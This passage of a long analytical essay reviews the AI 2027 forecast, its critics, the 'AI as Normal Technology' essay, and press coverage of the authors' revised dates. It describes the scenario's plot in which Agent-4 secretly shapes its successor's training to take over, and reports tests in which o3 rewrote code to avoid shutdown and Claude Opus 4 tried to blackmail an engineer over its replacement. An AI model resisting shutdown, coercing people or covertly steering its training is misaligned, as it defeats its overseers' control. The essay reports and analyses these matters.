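Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's, but on the faster curve it adds only about eight months. Starting ability also matters little. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, would meet Jurkovic's requirement in late 2028 on that curve, compared with 2042 at a constant doubling time. When a Reddit user whom titotal credited put 15 nanoseconds into the real simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

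Lifland responded to this in the supplement's appendix, arguing that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think it less likely that the doublings are already speeding up, because the reasons to expect a speed-up apply mainly to long tasks. That answers the objection about the nanosecond AI, but the original model started from a horizon of only 15 minutes, and in 40 to 45 percent of its runs the speed-up began there.

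The choice of 10 percent also has a large effect. The limit moves to September 2032 at 5 percent and to September 2027 at 15 percent, the figure in the misleading chart's caption. Lifland and Jurkovic used exactly 10 percent in every run with a speed-up and did not explain why. Lifland told Filan that the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape and people's wild disagreement about how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

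The team did have reasons to expect some speed-up. The time horizon METR measured had recently been doubling faster, although there were few data points. Lifland also thought that an AI able to do a hundred-year task would have nearly all the skills needed for a 500-year one, such as planning and noticing its own errors, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many new skills. And if AI will one day beat the best people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite by then, so the trend has to bend upward at some point.

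Titotal doubted the claim about skills, suspecting that an amateur with tutorials could do a week-long programming job but would need real experience to do a year-long one. The argument about infinity is better, but it leaves open when the curve bends and how sharply. Titotal found that two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's 11 data points well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months. Since the data can't distinguish between these curves, they don't support a forecast for 2027 very strongly.

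The model's second source of acceleration was the assumption that AI would increasingly help with AI research. Titotal ran this part backward and found that it implied research was moving about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. In the supplement, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up the improvement of training methods by 3 to 30 percent. In December 2025 the supplement's authors added a note about a bug in the same part of the code. In their example, AI makes research about three times as fast at the halfway point, instead of less than twice as fast as they had intended. They estimated that the error had changed the model's median date by about nine months.

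The team preferred its second model, which begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past scores, which reaches the level of the best humans in 2026. But the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters entered themselves, not the date from the curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and he said the curve had informed his judgment. A reader who saw the curve could easily have thought it fed directly into the result.

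Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors and promised corrections. They dropped one argument for the speed-up and agreed that they should have explained several things better. Lifland had already changed the models in May, after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. The changes moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. The largest correction was to account better for diminishing returns, the tendency of research to get harder as people make the easy discoveries.

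Kokotajlo and Lifland kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. The revised models still put the chance at roughly 25 to 40 percent. The two said the chance would stay above 10 percent even for someone who accepted the rest of the model but was sure the doublings would not speed up by themselves. Much of the forecast, though not all of it, therefore depended on the speed-up.

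They also replied that theirs was the least bad model available and asked what titotal would use instead. Titotal refused to offer one and recommended plans that would work whatever AI did. The two sides disagreed about what a forecast is for. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety has to make some guess about dates, and a rough model may be better than none. But a website visitor wanted to know whether the charts added anything to the authors' opinions, and a model can be the least bad available without adding anything. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for the critique, but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data and wished the title had not called the model "bad".

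In December 2025 the supplement gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Readers should have had this disclaimer in April. The year in the title came from Kokotajlo's own expectation, and Lifland explained Kokotajlo's reasoning to Filan. In early 2024, AIs seemed good at most things except long tasks, and companies had done little training on those. Kokotajlo thought perhaps a hundred or a thousand times more of that training would be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend suggested that AI would still be below the top score after 2027.

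Titotal's critique shows that the date had much less independent support than the website suggested, but it does not affect Kokotajlo's reasoning. That reasoning has its own weakness, which is that an AI can get top marks on every existing test and still be unable to do the job. The forecasters at FutureSearch emphasized this gap.

### FutureSearch's longer forecast

FutureSearch's forecasters put their own estimates into the team's second model and got a median of 2032 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. The model lists what an AI would still have to learn after matching the best humans on RE-Bench. For each item, the forecasters estimated how many months it would take at the pace of progress in 2024.

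| What the AI must still gain | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do month-long tasks | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
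| Total | 32.6 | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The totals show only roughly where the forecasters disagreed, because the model shortens the wait as AI begins to help with research. FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three about long tasks, the main subject of the argument over titotal's critique. Its later date came from the other items, especially feedback. In RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time. AIs did so 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts about three times, so the AIs may have been relying on trial and error. At a real company nobody supplies a score, and the AI would have to work out what dozens of colleagues want as they change their minds.

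Schwarz added that even a narrow job, such as making one piece of code run faster, involves choosing an approach, dividing the work among a team of agents and combining the results. He also warned that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. FutureSearch expected delays from research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government.

This criticism was the hardest for the AI 2027 team to dismiss as a misunderstanding, because FutureSearch had helped write the supplement. It also supports titotal's view that the result depended on judgment, since three sets of guesses in the same model gave medians five years apart. But the team was not trying to hide the disagreement, as it printed FutureSearch's numbers next to its own in the supplement's opening summary. Marcus called that page "thoughtful" but objected that it showed only that superhuman coding could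 arrive in 2027, while the story showed it arriving.

Six months after the launch, FutureSearch (2025) pointed to an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had much longer timelines. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would take a decade, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." By the following April, FutureSearch was less sure of its case. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) said that the scenario had once felt farfetched but that parts of it now seemed "scarily close" to reality. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at coding also made it very good at hacking, much like Agent-1 in AI 2027. The company had limited access to the model to about 40 organizations.

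FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031. It still thought a superhuman coder in March 2027 was unlikely and still believed in the bottlenecks, but wondered whether they would slow development as much as it had thought. The change is small given how impressed FutureSearch was, but it makes sense if the parallels were mostly about hacking and relations with the government, which are weak evidence of how soon AI can run a research project alone.

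### Whose interests the story served

Marcus shared the aim of AI 2027. He thought people were too passive about AI and that the United States had passed almost no laws on its risks. But he believed the scenario would speed up the race it warned about. AI companies raise enormous sums by telling investors that AGI is near, and an outside group was now making the same claim in better prose. He wrote that AI safety people too often end up as "a marketing department for OpenAI". He also thought that a plot built on conflict between the United States and China would feed the fears of hawks in both countries, who would then give the companies more money and power.

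Marcus wanted an international research project on AI safety, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and complained that AI 2027 never considers working with China. This is not quite accurate, because both endings include a deal between the United States and China. But he had a point, because the humans never cooperate while they could still decide the outcome. Superintelligent AIs work out both deals, and the one in the race ending is a trick.

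Another blogger went further and read the scenario as a funding pitch for OpenAI. In the slowdown ending, the president makes the other leading American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which the blogger took to be OpenAI. The blogger also noted that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings while the American one can be made safe, which makes safety and an American victory the same goal.

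A defender of the scenario published a point-by-point reply, arguing that the story would work equally well with another company in OpenBrain's place, that the authors had explicitly said they were not recommending any of it, and that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. The scenario also has two long passages on the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. It assumes that China would build a misaligned AI even without an American rival, so winning the race would not make China safe either.

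The defender also pointed out that the blogger had misread one of the scenario's predictions. The blogger thought AI 2027 predicted that AI would make OpenBrain's research 50 percent faster than its competitors', when AI 2027 was comparing OpenBrain with the same company working without AI. The blogger conceded the mistake but did not believe the corrected claim either.

The defender was more convincing about motives than about assumptions. A pitch for OpenAI would probably not have the company's product kill nearly everyone in the ending the authors thought more likely, and Kokotajlo had risked a fortune to keep his right to criticize his former employer. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they had "no desire to hype AI ourselves". But the blogger answered that leaving a company shows only that you disagree with it about something serious. Kokotajlo could still share OpenAI's other beliefs,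 for example that whoever has the most computing power will win. This is a fair point about anyone who learned about AI inside a leading company, even someone acting in good faith.

The blogger found the same narrow view in the plot. Agent-4 could escape from its data center, bribe officials or sell itself to another bidder, but it concentrates on secretly shaping its successor's training. The blogger argued that only someone who thinks about nothing but training would find that the most frightening possibility. The defender replied that this is Agent-4's plan for taking over, and that it works in the race ending. A patient AI might well prefer it to an escape that could alarm everyone. Still, the takeover story has a real gap, because the scenario doesn't explain why Agent-4 makes so little use of the alternatives.

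The only event that both sides could cite as evidence of the scenario's effects was Vance's answer to Douthat, which they interpreted in opposite ways. Nobody has shown that the scenario brought any company more money, and investors could already hear such claims about AGI from the companies' own leaders.

Even if Marcus was right about the effects, the forecast could still be true. An accurate warning about an arms race may well encourage one. That would be a reason to write the warning differently or not publish it, but not a reason to disbelieve it.

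### Date, takeover and presentation

The arguments over the curve and FutureSearch's estimates are about the date. Someone could accept every correction titotal proposed, move the superhuman coder to 2033, and still expect a misaligned AI to take over a few years later. The argument from multiplying probabilities also counts mainly against the date and the detailed plot.

A change in the date can still affect the chance of a takeover if progress afterward is also slower. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. Lifland later told Filan that his median for this gap was two years, counting from a somewhat easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. He gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. He found such slow transitions less pressing, because people could deal with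 them later. A sceptic who expects a slow transition, as the essay "AI as Normal Technology" did, therefore has an argument against the takeover as well as the date. Anyone who doubts that AIs will develop dangerous goals or be able to hide them also has an argument against the takeover, and it would apply just as much in 2040.

Marcus's comparison with Crichton and the complaint about the misleading chart are about presentation. The argument over whom the story helped is about both presentation and whether publishing was wise. The authors could have addressed some of these objections without changing the forecast. The team had considered calling the scenario "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Lifland told Filan that the chosen title had made readers focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median.

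## Essays that set AI 2027 against a slower forecast, May to November 2025

Twelve days after AI 2027 appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy. They had timed the essay for a symposium at the institute and did not write it as a reply to AI 2027, but from May onward several columnists wrote about the two documents together.

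Narayanan and Kapoor used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Both changed the world enormously, but people and institutions adopted them at their own pace and stayed in charge of them. They described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and dismissed the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

### From invention to adoption

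The essay distinguishes three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, when people change how they work. AI does most of its good and harm during adoption. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, from a talk at a World Bank conference, split adoption in two and list what slows each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
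| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Development of products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time needed to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

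Benchmark scores measure only the first row. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but *AI as Normal Technology* says this reveals remarkably little about whether it can practice law. The exam mostly tests subject knowledge, which suits a language model, and leaves out practical skills that are hard to put in a standardized test.

Counting users can mislead in the same way. By one estimate in the slides, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive, overall productivity rises by less than one percent.

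Some of the limits are physical or legal. Self-driving cars took decades to progress because they had to encounter rare situations on real roads to learn to handle them, and nobody would allow them there until they were fairly safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, added the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

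These are good reasons to doubt that robots would fill the economy within a year or two, which Douthat also doubted, but weaker reasons to doubt the first half of AI 2027, which takes place mostly inside one company. That company, OpenBrain, builds an AI programmer and puts it to work at once, without having to persuade a hospital or regulator. In his reply to the essay, Scott Alexander treated AI's ability to improve itself as the central question and was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles to powerful AI lie mostly outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did learn to improve itself.

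That answer works for hospitals, but not for a misaligned AI that its makers keep in-house, which doesn't need anyone else to adopt it. There, Narayanan and Kapoor relied on a separate argument, that people can control an AI even if its goals are wrong, which did not seem "particularly hard" to them. They reported that readers responded more strongly to the economic half of the essay, which deals less with a takeover.

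### A debate and two magazine essays

On 6 May 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, held a debate between Lifland and Kapoor. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a Substack account of the debate, reports that Lifland accepted Kapoor's slower future as plausible but thought his own more likely. They disagreed most about work. Kapoor expected many jobs to turn into monitoring and checking AI, while Lifland thought this stage would be brief because AIs would soon be better than people at the checking too. Both wanted companies to reveal more about what their models could do, and governments to prepare for sudden job losses.

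The Substack writer was undecided. The writer shared Narayanan and Kapoor's weariness with predictions of revolution, but suspected that businesses and governments would push past some of the bottlenecks the two describe because so much money and military power was at stake. The writer also found competition with China, which drives the plot of AI 2027, "somewhat absent" from their essay. This omission matters because a government that thinks it is in an arms race may waive the rules that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down.

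In "Two Paths for A.I.", which The New Yorker published on 27 May, Joshua Rothman talked to authors on both sides and did not choose between them. He complained that when experts split into rival groups, decision-makers can easily dismiss both and do nothing. He concluded that people could either remain passive or assert control over the technology.

This advice is useful to readers who can't judge which forecast is right, but it fits the slower one better. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have decades of ordinary decisions in which to assert control, whereas in AI 2027 a ten-person committee makes the last important choice in the autumn of 2027. His complaint about rival groups also applies, to some extent, to his own essay, which is built around two of them.

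A week later the technology scholar Ethan Zuckerman compared the documents in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). He opened by saying that bold claims are the best way to get attention in technology, and gave Kokotajlo as an example. He called Narayanan and Kapoor's paper important but "much less hyped". He also wrote that the scenario's AI releases its bioweapon in "the mid-2030s", but in the scenario this happens in mid-2030.

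Zuckerman's best evidence for slow change came from radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Nine years later the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. The example shows that a hospital can embrace a technology without shedding the workers it was supposed to replace. It is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo, who was predicting an AI that could do a radiologist's whole job and any new job the radiologist might move to.

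Although Zuckerman was "deeply sympathetic" to the slower forecast, he objected to the word "normal". For about a day that May, Musk's chatbot Grok had answered questions on many subjects with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. After more than 40 years of programming, Zuckerman was used to computers that did exactly what he told them, even when he made mistakes. Companies now had to restrain their chatbots with long written instructions, and the results could still surprise them. He thought that AI would spread slowly but was already strange, a combination of views found in neither document.

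Narayanan and Kapoor answered this objection in their September guide. They wrote that they had not meant AI was predictable, and that chatbots' harm to some users' mental health had surprised most observers. "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, they wrote, but it would not have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend scholarship, admired the label as a catchphrase and expected it to invite "constructive misinterpretation". A reader who knew only the two documents' titles would have thought that one side expected the world to end in 2027 and the other expected nothing much to happen, though neither side meant this.

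### AI 2027 without its rival

The Week also discussed AI 2027 that summer, in *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, a short digest of other people's opinion pieces. It began with Judd Rosenblatt in The Wall Street Journal, who described a test in which OpenAI's o3 model rewrote code to avoid being shut down. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read fictitious emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail the engineer. The digest then quoted Marcus, who called AI 2027 "a work of fiction", and ended with Steven Levy of Wired, who said that the leaders of nearly every big AI company expected superintelligence soon and admitted they had not worked out how to control it.

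The tests are evidence that an AI may work against the people in charge of it, at least when researchers have set up a situation to tempt it. They have almost no bearing on the year, which is the question in the headline. The digest quotes Marcus's view that there are probably many years or decades left to prepare, and Levy's report of what the executives expect, but gives no reason to trust either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay would have helped, because it at least explained what might take so long.

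*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in The Atlantic on 21 August, used AI 2027 as a sign of the mood among people who fear AI. Wong had talked to Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who both run organizations that try to stop AI from wiping out humanity. Soares told him that "we've run out of time" to build adequate safeguards. Wong described AI 2027 as a detailed hypothetical scenario by "apocalypse-minded researchers", and wrote that Soares, Hendrycks and others like them had given their warnings "with rather dramatic flourish". But the article's standfirst called the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss" as well as "more panicked". Wong seems to have come close to thinking the danger real even though he found the warnings theatrical.

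The Atlantic article came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a larger advance. Interest in the slower forecast jumped. By Narayanan and Kapoor's count, three New York Times opinion pieces examined it at length within about a month, one by Ezra Klein, one by David Wallace-Wells, and one by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu. The Economist also ran an article on it. Narayanan and Kapoor were pleased by the attention but thought that disappointment with one product was a poor reason to agree with them. They argued that AI's effects would be gradual even if its abilities kept improving rapidly, so, they wrote, an impressive new model should not count against them.

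They were right about this, and it shows a weakness in treating the two documents as rivals. A disappointing model counts against AI 2027, which predicts very fast AI progress, but it does little to support a theory about how slowly people adopt whatever AI can do. Someone who switched from the scenario to the essay because of GPT-5 would probably have switched back at the next breakthrough.

### Two forecasts and the views between them

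The columns made the gap between the two sides look wider than it was. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they were describing what they considered the median outcome, while AI 2027 described a faster path than its authors' median forecasts. Writers who compared the documents were therefore setting one team's middle guess against the other's fast one. At launch, a fairer comparison would have set AGI around 2028 to 2031 against changes that take decades. The disagreement would still have been large, but an ordinary-looking world at the end of 2027 would not have been enough to make the slower side seem right.

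The documents were also different kinds of forecast. Kokotajlo had told sceptics to write their own scenarios, and his team kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor what they thought the world would look like. The pair replied that 2027 would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that such scenarios made sense only to people who already shared the superintelligence view, and that human choices could lead to very different futures. This is a reasonable principle, but it makes their forecast harder to check than AI 2027. They also gave no probabilities, so nobody could tell how surprised they would be by AGI in 2030.

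Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In AI 2027, the AIs become indispensable to presidents and generals partly by being good at both. Alexander objected that humans were under no evolutionary pressure to become as good as possible at such things. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing AI with trained teams using modern tools, including AI, and not with an unaided human brain. They also thought that huge amounts of calculation help much less in forecasting than in chess. This is a clearer disagreement than most of the columnists found, and an experiment could help to settle it.

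Many views did not fit either document. FutureSearch expected a superhuman coder in the early 2030s, later than the scenario did but much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected one to replace programmers. Marcus thought AGI was years or decades away but still worried about losing control of it. Littlejohn feared what ordinary AI would do to jobs and politics. Someone who had read only the two documents might have placed any of them in one camp or the other.

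Narayanan and Kapoor defended the division, arguing that each document rested on a coherent understanding of how technology affects society and that anyone who mixed them risked an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They also said that only people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" could regard them as sceptics, and that their view might already be the middle ground. The remark about the bubble was fair, because their expectations for AI's effect on jobs were at the bolder end of economists' predictions.

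But according to the same guide, their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. That allows at least four coherent positions, of which the columns usually described two. Someone could believe that AI will spread slowly and still be impossible to control, or that it will transform the world quickly and stay obedient. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, for example, superintelligence arrives fast and obeys the committee.

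Narayanan and Kapoor later drew their own chart of this kind, with different axes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that might delay that change. People who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle score high on the first and low on the second. All three writers wanted to take both seriously. The chart is more informative than a line from "normal" to "apocalypse", although its axes leave out whether anyone can control the AI.

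### What the two sets of authors agreed on

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop that included Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team. Participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised when they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who also attended, then brought the two sets of authors together and drafted a statement for them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November on the blog of the magazine Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed it for AI 2027.

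Much of the list depends on the term "strong AGI". The authors used it to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The table lists the main points and the remaining disagreement on each.

| Subject | What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
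| Strong AGI within ten years | The world would not be normal at all | Whether companies can build it in a lab, or only through slow experience in the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI could beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How close that would bring AI to doing the job |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether such flaws will last much longer than ten years |
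| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could hold a strong AGI |
| A secret intelligence explosion | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether AI research can speed up that much |

The authors all thought that in early 2029 the world would "probably still look basically like it does today", with people still doing most jobs. This would probably have surprised anyone who had read only the columns. The AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", but in the scenario AIs have taken over military planning and filled special economic zones with robots by then. The article also gave new median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all later than at launch.

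The authors agree less than the list makes it seem. Several points are only that something is possible, or that it would not be very surprising. An author who gives an event a 15 percent chance and one who gives it 60 percent can both sign a sentence that calls it possible. The first row of the table is also partly a matter of definition, since the authors had defined strong AGI as the point at which AI can do virtually everything.

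That row is also hard to reconcile with AI 2027. The joint article says that automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically. In the scenario, research becomes 25 times faster once AI can do all of it, some months before AI can do everything else. A footnote addresses the conflict by saying the AI 2027 team expects AI to stop being normal "somewhat before" the first strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could read the same row as describing the next several decades.

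The policy agreements are more solid because they don't depend on a date. Both sides wanted independent audits of advanced AI, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and neither wanted current AIs to control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Most of these measures would make the events of AI 2027 harder to bring about, since in the scenario OpenBrain keeps its best models secret and the public learns about Agent-4 only from a leak. But the list leaves out the hardest question, whether governments should restrict AI development itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in April that drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power. Someone who expects strong AGI by 2030 would also see a serious risk in waiting to find out.

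The columnists described a real disagreement about the 2030s and beyond, but readers could easily have thought it was about the next two or three years. The joint article was clearer about this than any of the essays comparing the two documents, and it gave the medians alongside the claims. Ten days after it came out, the AI 2027 team added its note about the title year to the scenario's front page.

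## How the press reported the authors' later dates, November 2025 to April 2026

In the note of 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, with "somewhat longer" medians. By then the medians were longer still. That month Kokotajlo posted on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

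Over the next five months, the authors published a forecast that newspapers interpreted as a long delay, then another that moved the predicted dates earlier. British, Irish and American outlets covered the first, often inaccurately, but the second seems to have gone almost unnoticed.

### What the authors changed

The team released a new model on 31 December 2025, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Like the simpler of the two models behind AI 2027, it extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can do all of a company's coding. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best researchers at choosing experiments, and how fast progress would go after that. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had predicted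 January 2027 if the trend sped up by itself and September 2028 if it did not.

The authors' own forecasts, which also draw on their judgment, moved less than the model's. AI Futures Project listed their past medians in a clarification later in January. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought the dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By then the team's main milestone was the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

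| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | not given | not given |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | not given | not given |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | not given | not given |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
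| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The AGI dates for April 2026 follow from the authors' remark that those medians had come forward by about a year and a half.

Between the launch and January, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Nearly all of this change had happened by November, and neither date moved by more than about half a year between then and the January headlines. The new model still mattered, because Lifland had based his November forecast on its early results.

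A newspaper reader would also have misjudged why the model's dates moved later. AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the five-year version of the gap to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and treating the computing power needed for experiments as a constraint added another. The last year came from new estimates of the model's settings, and only about seven months of that reflected AI doing worse on METR's measure than the authors had expected.

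The later dates therefore came mostly from the authors correcting their own work. This is arguably more embarrassing for them than slow progress would have been, because they could have found these problems before publishing, while no forecaster can be blamed for every surprise.

### The January headlines

On 6 January The Guardian ran a report headed "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner published the full text under the same headline, without the word "Leading".

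The article was more accurate than its headline, which reported a delay to the date of humanity's destruction. The article told readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected a longer wait. It placed the killing of humanity in mid-2030, in "one possible ending". It gave separate dates for autonomous coding (the early 2030s) and superintelligence (2034), and it mentioned that the new forecast had no date for the destruction of humanity.

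The Guardian's main mistake was to attribute the new dates to Kokotajlo. The 2034 date came from the model's website, which showed results with Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was late 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year after coding was automated. The Guardian quoted his November post but stopped just before the words "around 2030", which referred to AGI. Although that wasn't his date for superintelligence, it might have made a reader question 2034.

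The Guardian also compared two different statistics. The old figure was the authors' most likely year, and the new one was the model's result with every setting at its median. Comparing the two can produce an apparent delay of several years even when a forecaster's views have not changed.

The experts in the article gave a reason for the delay that did not fit the team's account. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said people were pushing back their dates as they realized how "jagged" AI's performance is, meaning it does very well at some tasks and badly at others. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, doubted that anyone could simply fit a superintelligent military computer into twenty years of strategic documents. These are reasonable grounds for expecting slow change, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept both. But a reader would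 have assumed that such difficulties had changed the team's forecast, when most of the change came from the model's equations and inputs.

Other outlets followed the next day. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of "Humanity's End". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) had a more accurate headline, because the model did forecast superintelligence. A line beneath the headline reported that the doom scenario had been pushed back to 2030, but the scenario had put the killing of humanity in that year from the start.

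The least accurate version appeared in the American business magazine Inc. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario puts superintelligence eight months after that date and the killing, which happens in only one of its endings, about three years after it. Nothing in the plot explains April, which may have come from the month of publication. Sheridan used the same quotations from Murray, Marcus and Sam Altman as The Guardian, whose report gave the right date for the killing.

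Sheridan correctly reported that automated coding is how the scenario reaches superintelligence, and that the authors no longer expected events to follow the scenario's schedule. But she wrote that Kokotajlo now "doesn't know if and when" AI will destroy humanity, as if he had previously claimed to know. The new model forecasts what AI will be able to do and by when. It does not estimate whether AI would kill anyone, so it could not have changed his mind about that.

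In its clarification, AI Futures Project asked readers not to assume that these articles accurately represented its views. It named The Guardian, The Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, whose headline promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", and it also found errors in The Washington Post. It sorted the mistakes into three kinds:

| Mistake | Outlets, according to AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
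| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | The Guardian, Inc., Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a new median or median-based figure | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Taking the website's default figures, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

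The first complaint is slightly unfair to The Guardian, given what its article said about a "most likely" guess. The other two are correct, but the authors share the blame. They conceded that the comparison was "tricky" to get right because they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. The top left corner of the website showed whose settings were in use, but the team still changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

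The title "AI 2027" explains some of these mistakes better than others. A reporter who needs an old date to compare with a new one will naturally take the one in the title, especially when the front page had no warning about it for more than seven months. Kokotajlo's unqualified prediction to Roose encouraged the same mistake. But the title can't explain Sheridan's version, because it doesn't specify what happens in 2027. Anyone who read to the end of the race branch, or The Guardian's summary of it, would have known that people were still alive in 2029.

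### Postponed or refuted

Marcus had already responded to the November dates with a post headed "BREAKING". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he told readers they could rest more easily, but said the country had been building its policy and economy around a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled. He complained that the podcasts that shaped opinion in Washington had welcomed AI 2027 and refused to let him rebut it.

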